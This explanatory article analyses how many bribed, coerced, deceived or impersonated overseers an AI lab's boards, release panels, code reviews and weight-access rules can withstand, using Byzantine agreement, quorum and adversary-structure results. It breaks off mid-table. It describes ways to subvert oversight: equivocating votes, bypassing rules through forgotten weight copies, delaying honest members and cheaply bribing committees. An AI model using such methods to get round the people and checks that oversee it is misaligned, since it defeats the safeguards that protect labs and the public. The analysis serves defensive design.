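# How many compromised overseers an AI lab's decision structure can tolerate

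## What does it mean for a decision structure to tolerate compromised overseers?

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models and offer access to them. In each lab, a small number of people make the most consequential decisions: who runs the company, which models the public can use, what engineers may change in systems already in service, and who may handle the files that make up a model. A lab's decision structure is the set of rules for who must agree to each decision. These rules guard against honest mistakes and against the possibility that an outsider has bribed, threatened or fooled the person in charge.

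In engineering, fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working while some of its parts fail. Computer scientists extended the idea to parts that send false information, and cryptographers extended it to secret keys whose holders may become dishonest. For a lab, the question is how many of the people whose agreement matters an adversary can control before the group approves something it should refuse or can no longer approve anything.

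Here, an overseer is a person or system whose approval, refusal or vote counts in a lab's decision. Advisers, however senior, are not overseers if the decision can go ahead over their objection.

### Four kinds of decision

A company's board of directors normally controls it and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, so whoever picks the directors has power over the rest of the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that five trustees with no financial interest in the company form a separate body with a say over its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned public sale of shares, the trustees generally elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. Under the same plan, the seven co-founders, through their own company, receive a single share just before the sale is complete that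 carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Executives usually decide whether to release a model, after specialists report on what it can do and how dangerous that is. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the trustees must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers already impose similar risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a person they designate decides. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot "filibuster", and the board can reverse the decision. According to its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), Google gives the decision to a group, Google DeepMind's Launch Review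 forum.

The text of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. But in May OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it to the company's newest model.

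Changing a running system is a smaller and far more frequent decision. Suppose an engineer wants to alter the filter that screens users' requests for help with weapons. At most software companies, a second engineer reads the new code and approves it before it takes effect. OpenAI wants several people to review and approve changes to critical infrastructure.

The last kind of decision is about access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission or safeguards. A researcher might ask to read the weights for an experiment, and a colleague or a security team would typically decide. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for handling such requests, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Under these plans, access would expire and would require authorisation by more than one party, a justification,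 approval by an employee, and a prompt on a hardware security device.

### What counts as compromise

A compromised overseer no longer makes decisions as the role requires. The cause may be bribery, coercion, deception, impersonation or divided loyalty. A 2024 study by RAND, a US research organisation, catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, many of which involve people.

Bribery is the most familiar route. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied on his own bureau, claimed he did it purely for money. A bribe can also be disguised, for example as a fee for trying out a "demo product", so that the employee believes the arrangement is legitimate. Threats can be physical, legal or financial, and can target friends and family as well. An adversary can also create leverage by persuading someone to copy a single file as a seemingly harmless favour, then threatening to report them for it.

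A deceived overseer means to do the job properly but approves the wrong thing. RAND stresses that adversaries rarely have to reveal who they are and can tailor their story to the listener. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a scheme that would supposedly slow it down.

When an overseer's credentials are stolen, someone else can approve decisions in their name without their involvement. Attackers broke into the US government's personnel office with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor, in a breach that affected tens of millions of records. Carelessness often makes this kind of theft possible, and according to the same study, people with no malicious intent account for a large portion of insider risk.

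People can have divided loyalties before they are hired. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for it for more than a decade while working inside US intelligence. States can also train candidates and help them get sensitive posts, or gain leverage over a whole organisation by investing in it.

Each way of compromising an overseer needs its own remedy. Hardware security keys make a stolen password less useful but don't prevent bribery. Personal protection for key staff, which RAND includes in the highest of its five security levels, helps against threats. Vetting may reveal a conflict of interest, but an overseer with a clean record can still believe a false report, so overseers also need a second source of information.

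An approval rule does not distinguish between any of these cases, because it only counts approvals. An approval from a bribed director adds one to the total, and so does an approval from a thief with the director's password. The usual method is to assume that all compromised overseers work together to do the most damage they can. This overstates the danger from some of them, since a deceived overseer may change their mind on learning the facts, and the owner of a stolen password can still raise the alarm. But the assumption errs on the safe side, because a structure that survives the worst case also survives the milder ones.

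Labs still have to choose which compromises to plan for. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it then applied to its more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a state. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic goes much further for models that could automate AI research, recommending controls that bind every employee "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

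### The threshold arithmetic

The simplest rule for a group is a k-of-n approval threshold, under which an action goes ahead once k of the n overseers approve it. This rule can fail through a wrongful approval, where an action that honest overseers would have refused goes ahead, or a wrongful block, where an action that honest overseers would have approved is stopped. A structure's tolerance for a given failure is the largest number of compromised overseers at which that failure is still impossible. The two tolerances generally differ, so the failure has to be specified.

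Let f be the number of compromised overseers, which leaves n − f honest ones.

Every honest overseer refuses a bad proposal, so it can get at most f approvals, all from compromised overseers. A proposal needs k approvals to pass, so wrongful approval is impossible as long as f ≤ k − 1.

When a proposal is good, every honest overseer approves it and the compromised ones withhold their approval, so it receives n − f approvals. It fails only if n − f is smaller than k, so a wrongful block is impossible as long as f ≤ n − k. Not responding has the same effect as refusing, so an overseer whom an adversary has merely made unreachable also counts as compromised.

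Adding the two tolerances gives

(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1.

The total depends only on the size of the group, and the threshold k divides it between the two failures. Raising k by one protects against one more compromised overseer trying to force a wrongful approval, but one fewer trying to force a wrongful block. Increasing protection against both requires adding people.

A lab that wants protection against both failures at once is limited by the smaller of the two tolerances. The tolerances sum to n − 1, so the smaller one can be at most (n − 1)/2, rounded down. With an odd number of overseers, a simple majority achieves this maximum.

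| Rule | Tolerance against wrongful approval (k − 1) | Tolerance against wrongful block (n − k) | Tolerance against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A structure with a single decision-maker tolerates no compromised overseers. If a second person must also approve, one compromised overseer can no longer push an action through alone, but either of the two can block every action. Adding a third overseer while keeping the threshold at two approvals prevents any one person from blocking the others. Adding a fourth doesn't increase the balanced tolerance, which stays at 1 whether the threshold is two or three.

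Two decision structures can tolerate the same number of compromised overseers but carry different risks. Requiring approval from 2 of 2 overseers or from 2 of 3 prevents one compromised overseer from forcing a wrongful approval. But an adversary must win over both overseers under 2 of 2, while any of three pairs will do under 2 of 3. If each overseer independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an adversary could force an approval would be 0.25% under 2 of 2 and about 0.7% under 2 of 3. Under 3 of 5, there are ten possible trios, and the adversary will look for the one that is easiest to compromise.

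### Forcing sets and blocking sets

A forcing set is a group of overseers who can make a decision pass whatever the others do, and a blocking set is a group who can stop it whatever the others do. Under k of n, any k overseers are a forcing set and any n − k + 1 are a blocking set. Each of these numbers is one more than the corresponding tolerance in the table. For 5 of 7, it takes five people to force an action and three to block it.

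A group is a blocking set exactly when the people outside it are too few to force the decision. Compromised overseers therefore cannot force a wrongful approval as long as the honest overseers still form a blocking set, and they cannot wrongfully block a decision as long as the honest overseers still form a forcing set.

This version also covers structures whose members have different powers, where a bare count would mislead. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to an ordinary release. Together they are a forcing set, and each alone is a blocking set. At OpenAI, the chief executive alone can force a release unless the board reverses it. Even a unanimous Safety Advisory Group is neither a forcing set nor a blocking set. Corrupting all its members might distort the advice that reaches the chief executive, but it would not determine the decision.

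It also matters which action is put to the vote. If releases need five votes out of seven and three of the voters are compromised, those three cannot force the release of a dangerous model. But if the model is already in public use and withdrawing it also takes five votes, they can keep it there. A high threshold makes it harder to change what happens by default, so a lab needs to decide what happens when a vote fails before it picks a threshold.

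### The assumptions behind the table

The derivation assumes that honest overseers judge correctly. Real overseers make mistakes, which do the most harm when a structure is close to its limit. Suppose each honest overseer has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving a bad proposal, and approval requires 5 of 7 overseers. With nobody compromised, at least five must err for the proposal to pass, which has a probability of about 0.02%. With four compromised, which is still within the tolerance in the table, one error among the remaining three is enough, and the probability rises to 27%. In practice, a lab would want to stay well below the stated tolerance.

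All overseers must also see the same proposal. An adversary may tell them different things about it, which computer scientists call equivocation, and so collect approvals that appear to be for one action but are actually for several.

The table is correct however overseers come to be compromised, but a tolerance of 3 is reassuring only if three overseers are harder to corrupt than one. That requires them to fail separately, with no common-cause compromise, in which one event or pressure compromises several overseers at once.

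The result of the vote also has to take effect. A board that votes to reverse a release depends on staff to carry out the reversal, and the reversal cannot recover weights that someone has already copied.

Finally, the rule works only if nobody can bypass it. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to bypass a security system altogether. If five people guard the main copy of the weights and one engineer holds a forgotten backup, the effective rule for stealing the model is 1 of 1. The power to choose the overseers can also let someone bypass the rule. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group. Even if the group had a binding vote, a compromised chief executive could in time replace the members who used it.

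## When does an honest majority fail to be enough?

The threshold arithmetic depends on everyone seeing the same proposal and the same count. They may not if someone calls the members one by one, or if members hear from a colleague how the others voted. A compromised member can then equivocate, saying yes to one colleague and no to another, and the honest members may act on opposite decisions even though they are the majority. Computer scientists have studied this failure since about 1980 and know how many honest participants are needed to prevent it.

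### The generals' problem

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, each led by a general who can communicate with the others only by messenger. The generals need to agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors who want to stop the loyal ones from agreeing. Engineers now use the term Byzantine fault for any failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including lying and plotting with others.

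The generals could each send their opinion to everyone else and follow the majority. But this works only if all the loyal generals count the same list of opinions, and a traitor can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. Lamport and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to a single sender. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
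- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If the generals can do this for one sender, they can repeat it with each general as the sender and then count the opinions. In a lab, the sender, or "commander", is whoever reports something, such as a director reporting a vote or an evaluator reporting a test result.

### Why three people cannot cope with one liar

Suppose a commander and two lieutenants exchange messages, and at most one of the three is a traitor. A lieutenant knows who sent him a message, but because it is unsigned, he cannot prove to anyone else what it said.

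Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 or the commander must be lying. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is lying, he sent two different orders and Lieutenant 2 is honestly repeating the one he got. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both cases, so he cannot tell who is lying. Any procedure that makes him obey a loyal commander will also make him attack when the commander is a traitor.

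Lieutenant 2 has the same difficulty if the commander tells him to retreat and Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 2 has to retreat.

A treacherous commander can put both lieutenants in this position by ordering Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both are loyal and follow the procedure, but they do opposite things. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a liar can keep telling the same lie. Lamport and colleagues warned that informal arguments about such procedures are often wrong, but they had published a rigorous proof of this result two years earlier.

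In a lab, an evaluator might tell one release approver that a model passed its safety tests and tell another that it failed. Two of the three people are honest, but when the approvers compare notes, each learns only that someone is lying, not whether it is the evaluator or the other approver.

### Four people can

With a third lieutenant, the loyal generals can succeed. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants, and each of them tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. He retreats if there is no majority, and he treats a missing message as an order to retreat.

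If a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 2, and something arbitrary from Lieutenant 3. The majority is for attacking, and Lieutenant 2 reaches the same result.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. He might send "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the other. The lieutenants accurately tell each other what they received, so each has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and they all attack. Whatever the commander sends, the lieutenants have the same three reports, so they make the same choice.

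In general, n participants can cope with f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

It takes four generals to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three, and no procedure can work with fewer. Suppose six generals could tolerate two traitors. Then three generals could use the same procedure, with each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would still work. But three generals cannot tolerate one traitor, so six cannot tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues showed that the limit is the same even if the lieutenants only have to agree roughly, by attacking within ten minutes of one another.

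The procedure also becomes laborious as the number of traitors grows. With seven generals and two traitors, a single order takes three rounds and 156 messages. A board couldn't work like that, so it needs another way to prevent equivocation.

### What signatures change

The three-general proof relies on Lieutenant 1 being unable to check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge or alter them, Lieutenant 1 can check. A treacherous lieutenant then cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. A treacherous commander can still sign two different orders, but once the lieutenants exchange them, both see his signature on each and know he is a traitor. They then both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as to retreat.

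If there are several traitors, one could hold back a second signed order and show it to a single loyal lieutenant at the last moment, too late for him to pass it on. To prevent this, everyone who forwards an order adds a signature, and an order that arrives in a later round needs more signatures to count. In the last round it needs more signatures than there are traitors, so at least one signer must be loyal and have already sent the order to everyone else. According to *Good-case Early-Stopping Latency of Synchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2023), this method works for any number of traitors short of the whole group. It takes f + 1 rounds to tolerate f traitors, and Dolev and Strong proved that no deterministic method has a better worst case.

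These results are about broadcast, which means getting all the honest participants to record the same statement from one sender. The statement may still be false, and the honest participants may still be outvoted. If five of seven directors are compromised, the two honest ones can agree on how everybody voted and still lose. For a majority vote, signatures lower the requirement back to n ≥ 2f + 1, as in the threshold arithmetic.

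Lamport and colleagues noted that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This is less reassuring for a lab, because if honest directors are split over whether a model is safe to release, half of them may have missed something important. A single bribe is also most likely to change the outcome when the board is split.

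### Why deadlines matter

Signatures expose a liar only when the people who received conflicting messages compare them. The signed procedure therefore needs a known limit on how long a message can take, and clocks that roughly agree, so that participants know when to stop waiting.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, examined what happens without such a limit on message delays. In one version of their model, messages may be late or lost until some moment that nobody knows in advance, and arrive promptly after that. Under these conditions, the one-third limit applies again, even with signatures.

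The proof divides the participants into three groups. For example, six directors, two each in London, New York and San Francisco, might have to decide whether to release a model or hold it back. Their procedure is meant to work even if two of them are compromised, so it has to let London and New York decide without San Francisco, whose directors may never reply. If all four directors in London and New York want to release the model, they decide to release it. Likewise, if all four in New York and San Francisco want to hold it back, they can decide that without London.

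Now suppose the New York pair is compromised, London favours release, San Francisco favours holding, and messages between London and San Francisco are slow. The New York directors send signed votes for release to London and signed votes for holding to San Francisco. London sees exactly what it would see if San Francisco had dropped out and everyone else agreed, so it decides to release. San Francisco likewise decides to hold. The signatures are all genuine and will eventually prove that the New York directors lied, but only after both sides have acted.

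| | Unsigned messages | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Known time limit | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 2f + 1 for a majority vote; any f below n for broadcast |
| No reliable time limit for a while | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 |

Dwork and colleagues cite earlier proofs that if messages never become reliably prompt, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision when even one participant might simply stop responding.

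An adversary can also exploit delays without corrupting anyone. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, warned that an attacker can delay messages from honest machines until the others take them for faulty and exclude them. This is generally easier than taking over the machines. Similarly, in an AI lab, it may be easier to keep a director off a call than to bribe her.

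### The overlap argument

The one-third limit also follows from counting how many people two decisions must have in common. Suppose a decision takes effect once q of n members have approved it. Two conflicting decisions need 2q approvals between them, but there are only n people, so at least 2q − n people must have approved both. An honest member would never do that. Conflicting decisions are therefore impossible if the overlap is larger than the number of compromised members:

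2q − n > f.

As in the threshold arithmetic, compromised members cannot block a decision by refusing to answer as long as

q ≤ n − f.

Putting the largest allowed value, q = n − f, into the overlap condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) applied this reasoning to data copied across many servers. In distributed computing, a quorum is a group large enough to settle a decision. When the data carry signatures and f of the n members are liars, a quorum of (n + f + 1)/2 members, rounded up, is enough. With seven members and two liars, the quorum is five.

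### Seven directors and a weekend of phone calls

A board of seven needs four votes to decide whether to release a model, and someone polls the directors privately. Three want to release it and three want to hold it back. The seventh tells each group that he agrees with them. Both groups count four votes, and the engineers receive conflicting instructions. In the threshold table, a 4-of-7 rule tolerated three compromised overseers, but here it fails with only one.

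If a board of seven directors needs five votes to act, any two groups of five share at least three members. Two compromised directors can vote with both camps, but each camp then needs three honest directors, and there are only five. Three compromised directors could succeed if the four honest ones split evenly, because each camp would then have five votes.

| Votes needed out of 7 | Tolerance against wrongful approval (q − 1) | Tolerance against contradictory decisions (2q − n − 1) | Tolerance against wrongful block (n − q) |
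|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The tolerance against contradiction plus twice the tolerance against blocking always equals n − 1. So a group that tolerates one more member who blocks must tolerate two fewer who equivocate, or one fewer when everyone shares one count. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for computer systems in fractions. Suppose a system avoids contradictions as long as the adversary controls less than a fraction α of participants, and keeps making decisions as long as the adversary controls less than β. Then α + 2β can be at most 1 when delays have no reliable limit at first, and α + β can be at most 1 when the limit is known.

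This assumes that an honest director never approves both sides, so she must recognise when two proposals conflict. She might approve "the release plan" on Saturday and "the revised schedule" on Sunday without noticing that one cancels the other. In Castro and Liskov's system, every request has a number and a short fingerprint of its contents, and an honest machine won't accept different contents under the same number in the same round of leadership. A company can get much the same protection by numbering its resolutions and attaching the exact text.

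The staff who carry out a decision also need to find out what it was. If they read a signed resolution, a compromised director cannot alter it. If they phone the directors instead, the honest directors who know about the decision have to outnumber the liars among those who answer. Malkhi and Reiter showed that this requires more than four times as many directors as liars (n > 4f), so a board of seven could tolerate only one liar.

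### Meetings, minutes and signed resolutions

*On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* points out that equivocation involves a liar and two honest people who hear different things. If every statement reaches everyone at once, nobody can equivocate, and n > 2f is enough even without signatures.

Company law already pushes boards in this direction. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so their boards act under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. At a meeting, a majority of all the directors must normally be present, and a majority of those present decides. Directors can join by phone or other equipment if all the participants can hear each other. A board can also act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing or electronically, so getting four of seven directors to agree in separate phone calls isn't enough.

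The rule for written consent corresponds to the bottom row of the table. It gives the most protection against contradiction, but any director can block a decision. A director also cannot use written consent to avoid the quorum requirement, which in company law is the number of directors who must be present. In a case published by Delaware Courts, Farley, the only director left on a three-seat board, tried to issue himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. The court found that he could not do this at a meeting, because one director is not a majority of three, or by signing a consent alone.

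Companies can weaken these protections by lowering the quorum in their bylaws, which the Delaware Code allows down to a third of the directors. On a board of seven, that means three people. Two groups of three with no members in common could then meet separately and make opposite decisions without anyone lying, unless the rules on giving notice of meetings prevented it. With the usual quorum of four, at least one director would have to attend both meetings, and an honest one would tell the later meeting what the earlier one had decided.

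Minutes let people check afterwards what a meeting decided. In *Attested Append-Only Memory*, Chun, Maniatis and colleagues proposed a similar record for computers, a small trusted log that a machine can add to but not rewrite, so it cannot show different histories to different people. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* credits this work with the term "equivocation" for this behavior. With such a log, a system works if fewer than half of its machines are faulty, instead of fewer than a third.

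But the log has to be trustworthy, and people have to see it in time. Delaware law gives an officer the duty of recording board meetings. If that officer reports to an executive whose conduct the board is judging, the executive can pressure the person who keeps the record. The law also requires the company to file written consents with the minutes, but only after it has taken the action. If the action is irreversible, such as publishing model weights, the filing would reveal a contradiction too late. A lab could prevent this by telling staff not to act until they have seen the filed resolution.

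*Streamlining Board Approvals*, a note by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, recommends that a written consent include the resolutions, the agreements the board is approving and enough information for an informed judgement. A signature on the full text is much harder to reuse for another purpose than an email reply of "yes". The facts can still change after a director signs, because Delaware allows her consent to take effect up to 60 days later. She can withdraw it before then, but she won't know she has reason to unless she hears about the change.

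A good meeting can't make up for directors having received different evidence beforehand. Lamport and colleagues noted the same problem in processors that vote on a result. The vote is reliable only if all the working processors start from the same input, but a faulty sensor may give them different readings. Connecting them all to one wire doesn't fix this, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1, so the processors have to compare what they received.

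For directors, the equivalent is a single evidence file that all of them can read and that shows who added each item. Delaware law doesn't require one, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, even if the officers told other directors something different. Separate briefings also make it harder to investigate a complaint like the one OpenAI's directors made in 2023, that their chief executive had not been consistently candid with them. But a shared file only ensures that the directors have the same evidence, so a false report in it will mislead all of them.

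Section 141 covers boards of directors and their committees. It doesn't apply to a release forum made up of executives or to engineers who approve changes over chat, so labs have to write their own rules for these groups.

### When the limit applies to people

One objection is that boards are not message-passing networks. Directors know each other, can ask follow-up questions and may remember who has misled them before. If two factions claim to have made opposite decisions, a court can settle the dispute. The proofs also assume an adversary who controls every message delay and whose accomplices never make mistakes, and few real conspiracies are that competent.

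Much of this is true, so we shouldn't expect boards to split in two very often. But most of these advantages depend on directors talking to one another and comparing what they have heard, and the one-third limit matters when they stop. In an emergency, which an adversary can wait for or create, someone may say there is no time for a meeting and offer to speak to each director individually.

Courts are a better reason for optimism, because a contradiction does less harm if a court can reverse it. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden studied computer systems that recover from contradictions automatically. If participants sign contradictory messages, the signatures can prove who lied, so the system can expel the liars and restore a single history. One of their systems normally withstands an adversary controlling less than a third of participants. With recovery, it suffers at most one contradiction if the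 adversary controls less than five-ninths.

But recovery works only if messages sent around the time of the attack arrive within a known time limit, and it requires cancelling recent decisions. The paper also points out that, during an attack, there may be no outside administrator whose rulings everyone accepts. A court can settle a dispute between directors who reach opposite decisions about a budget, but nobody can recall model weights that one faction has already published.

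An honest majority is enough when the members decide in one conversation that all of them can hear, or when nobody acts until everyone has had a fixed time to compare signed votes. If members hear about votes separately and can't prove what they heard, or have to act before they can compare signatures, the one-third limit applies. A board of seven can then tolerate two compromised members instead of three, and only if it requires five votes. A body of five, the size of Anthropic's trust, can tolerate one instead of two, and needs four votes. The limit fits AI reviewers that exchange messages over a network better than it fits directors. Pairs in which both people must approve don't have this problem, because two conflicting decisions can go ahead only if both people approve both decisions.

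## When do several overseers count as only one?

The thresholds in the last two sections apply only if an adversary has to compromise each overseer separately. One forged report can deceive a whole board, and a thief with one administrator's password can approve things in everybody's name. If the same event would compromise all five members of a group, the group gives little more protection than one person.

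### What independence is worth

Suppose an action needs three approvals out of five, and each overseer has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. There are ten possible trios, so the chance that exactly three overseers are compromised is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%.

The chance that exactly four are compromised is 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or about 0.003%, and the chance for all five is negligible. The total is about 0.12%. A single decision-maker with the same 5% risk would be about 43 times as likely to fail.

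Now add a 2% chance of one event that compromises all five. In the other 98% of cases the first calculation still applies, so the chance of a compromised majority is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116 ≈ 2.1%.

That is 18 times the original risk, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Halving the chance of that event brings the total down to 1.1%. Either halving each member's own risk or expanding the group to nine members with a threshold of five only brings it down to 2.0%.

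The shared event also raises each member's overall risk from 5% to 6.9%, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. But if we lower the members' separate risks until each member's overall risk is 5% again, the chance of a compromised majority is still 2.0%, more than 17 times the chance in the group without a shared event. Vetting the members one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each member's risk is the same in both groups.

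The 2% is an illustration, and a real lab would struggle to estimate its own figure. But the board's total chance of failure can never be lower than the chance of the shared event. A lab that wants its board to fail less than once in a thousand cases has to show that no single event has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of compromising a majority.

### What ties overseers together

Several overseers may count as only one if they owe their seats to the same person or group. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group, so a compromised leader could put pressure on the whole group. An adversary who controlled Anthropic's trustees would not need to approach each of the directors they elect. Similarly, when an engineer picks their own second approver, that approver owes the role to the engineer. Trustees who elect their own successors can also grow more alike over time.

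Shared equity also ties overseers together. If the directors all hold shares in the lab, they all have an incentive to approve a profitable but risky release, even if nobody bribes them. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they avoid this tie but not the others.

Overseers also tend to share a source of information. Seven directors who read the same safety report may form different opinions about it, but if the report is false, it will probably mislead all of them. Similarly, several copies of one AI model reviewing the same code are likely to miss the same things.

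If overseers share an employer, that employer can threaten all their jobs and usually runs the login system they use. Overseers with different employers may still approve requests through the same software, and whoever controls that software controls what they see. Malkhi and Reiter described a similar problem with computers, where an attacker is more likely to compromise servers together if they have the same administrators or identical hardware and software.

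### Counting groups instead of heads

A lab can account for these ties by listing the events that would compromise more than one overseer and whom each event would affect. It can then work out the fewest events an adversary needs, rather than the fewest people.

Suppose a release panel has seven members and needs five approvals. Three members are executives who report to the same boss, two are safety specialists who rely on the same evaluation team, and two are outsiders with no ties to anyone. By head count, the panel can tolerate four compromised members without a wrongful approval and two without a wrongful block. But pressure from the boss and a false report from the evaluation team would together produce five approvals, so the panel can tolerate only one such event without a wrongful approval. It can't tolerate even one without risking a wrongful block, because three refusals are enough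 to block a release and the boss controls three votes.

The panel can raise its tolerances without changing its members. Malkhi and Reiter treated each cluster of servers that might fail together as a single "super-element". The panel could likewise give one vote to the executives, one to the safety specialists and one to each outsider, and require three of the four votes to approve. Forcing an approval would then take three separate events and blocking one would take two, so the tolerances would rise to two for forced approvals and one for blocked ones. Adding a fourth executive would make no difference, since the executives would still share one vote.

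This works when each person belongs to one group. In practice the ties overlap. For example, a safety specialist may report to the executives' boss and also hold shares. Cryptographers have a more general method for these cases.

### Lists of groups that could fall together

The designer replaces the number f with a list of all the groups that might be compromised together, which Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer called an adversary structure. If a group is on the list, every smaller group within it is too, so the designer only needs to write down the groups that aren't part of a larger one. The design has to survive the compromise of any one listed group, without anyone knowing in advance which it will be. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), Malkhi and Reiter independently introduced the same idea under the name "fail-prone system".

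Hirt and Maurer were studying secure multi-party computation, in which people calculate something together without revealing their private inputs. For example, colleagues might work out their average income without learning each other's salaries. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarise when this is possible for every calculation:

- If compromised participants follow the procedure but leak what they know, no two listed groups may cover everyone.
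- If compromised participants may do anything at all, no three listed groups may cover everyone.
- If everyone can also broadcast to the whole group, and a tiny chance of error is acceptable, the two-group condition is enough even for participants who may do anything.

The familiar limits are the special case in which the list contains every group of f people. No two of these groups can cover all n people when n > 2f, and no three can when n > 3f.

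The same conditions apply to approvals. Suppose that A and B report to the same executive, C and D rely on the same evaluation team, and E is an outside director. The largest groups on the list are {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. No two of these groups include all five people, so the two-group condition holds. If all five meet in one room, a 3-of-5 rule prevents any listed group from forcing or blocking an approval. No group has the three votes needed to force one, and if any group refuses, at least three people remain to approve.

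But the three groups together cover all five people, so the three-group condition fails. If the members vote by separate phone calls and cannot delay the decision to compare notes, C, D and E must be able to decide without A and B, who might never answer, and A, B and E must be able to decide without C and D. Only E takes part in both decisions, so if E is compromised, A and B can reach one conclusion while C and D reach the opposite one.

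The lab could fix this by giving D a separate source of evidence. The list becomes {A, B}, {C}, {D} and {E}, and no three of these groups include every overseer. A safe rule gives A and B one joint vote and requires three votes out of four. The lab has to either decide in advance which of the two casts the joint vote or count it only when both agree. If either could cast it, A, C and D could approve one plan while B, D and E approved another, and D would be the only overseer to approve both.

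Under a head count, the lab would need seven people here, because two of them might be compromised together and n has to exceed 3f. The list shows that five are enough, since only one pair is tied. *Multi-party computation*, Hirt's doctoral thesis (2001), also showed that a design can tolerate some unusually large conspiracies if it gives up protection against certain smaller ones. For instance, the five-person group could survive the joint compromise of A, B and C if the lab were certain that nobody could compromise E.

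Ties can also leave a lab less protected than one would expect from the number of overseers. Suppose D goes back to sharing C's evidence, and E accepts a large grant of shares whose value depends on the executive who manages A and B. The list is now {A, B, E} and {C, D}, which together include every overseer. No approval rule can now protect against both failures. If C and D are compromised and refuse to approve anything, A, B and E must be able to act without them. But a rule that allows this also lets A, B and E approve whatever they like if they are the ones compromised.

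Malkhi and Reiter turned such lists into rules for forming quorums. Their simplest rule makes one quorum for each listed group, consisting of everyone outside that group. When the data carry signatures, this rule works if any rule does, and it works exactly when no three listed groups together include everyone. Without signatures, the condition is stricter, and no four listed groups may together include everyone. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still starts from the three-group condition.

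With five people there are only 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, so a lab could check them all in an afternoon and list the failures its design can survive. It would have to decide who may read the list, because readers could also work out which failures the design can't survive. Malkhi and Reiter examined systems whose users can't see the list. Those users have to accept whichever answer they receive most often, and the system works only if at most a fifth of its servers lie.

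Ties between overseers are more dangerous when nobody has written them down. Some arose by chance, and an adversary can create others by paying people.

### How to buy a committee for three cents

Bribing several people need not cost more than bribing one. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that bribing a group can cost almost nothing if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from the rest.

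An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2004), explains the method with three neighbours who own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, and needs two of their three votes. Suppose each neighbour would lose the equivalent of $1 million from the sale. The developer promises each of them a cent for voting yes, plus $1 million if that vote turns out to be decisive.

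A neighbour who considers this offer has to think about what the other two might do.

| The other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
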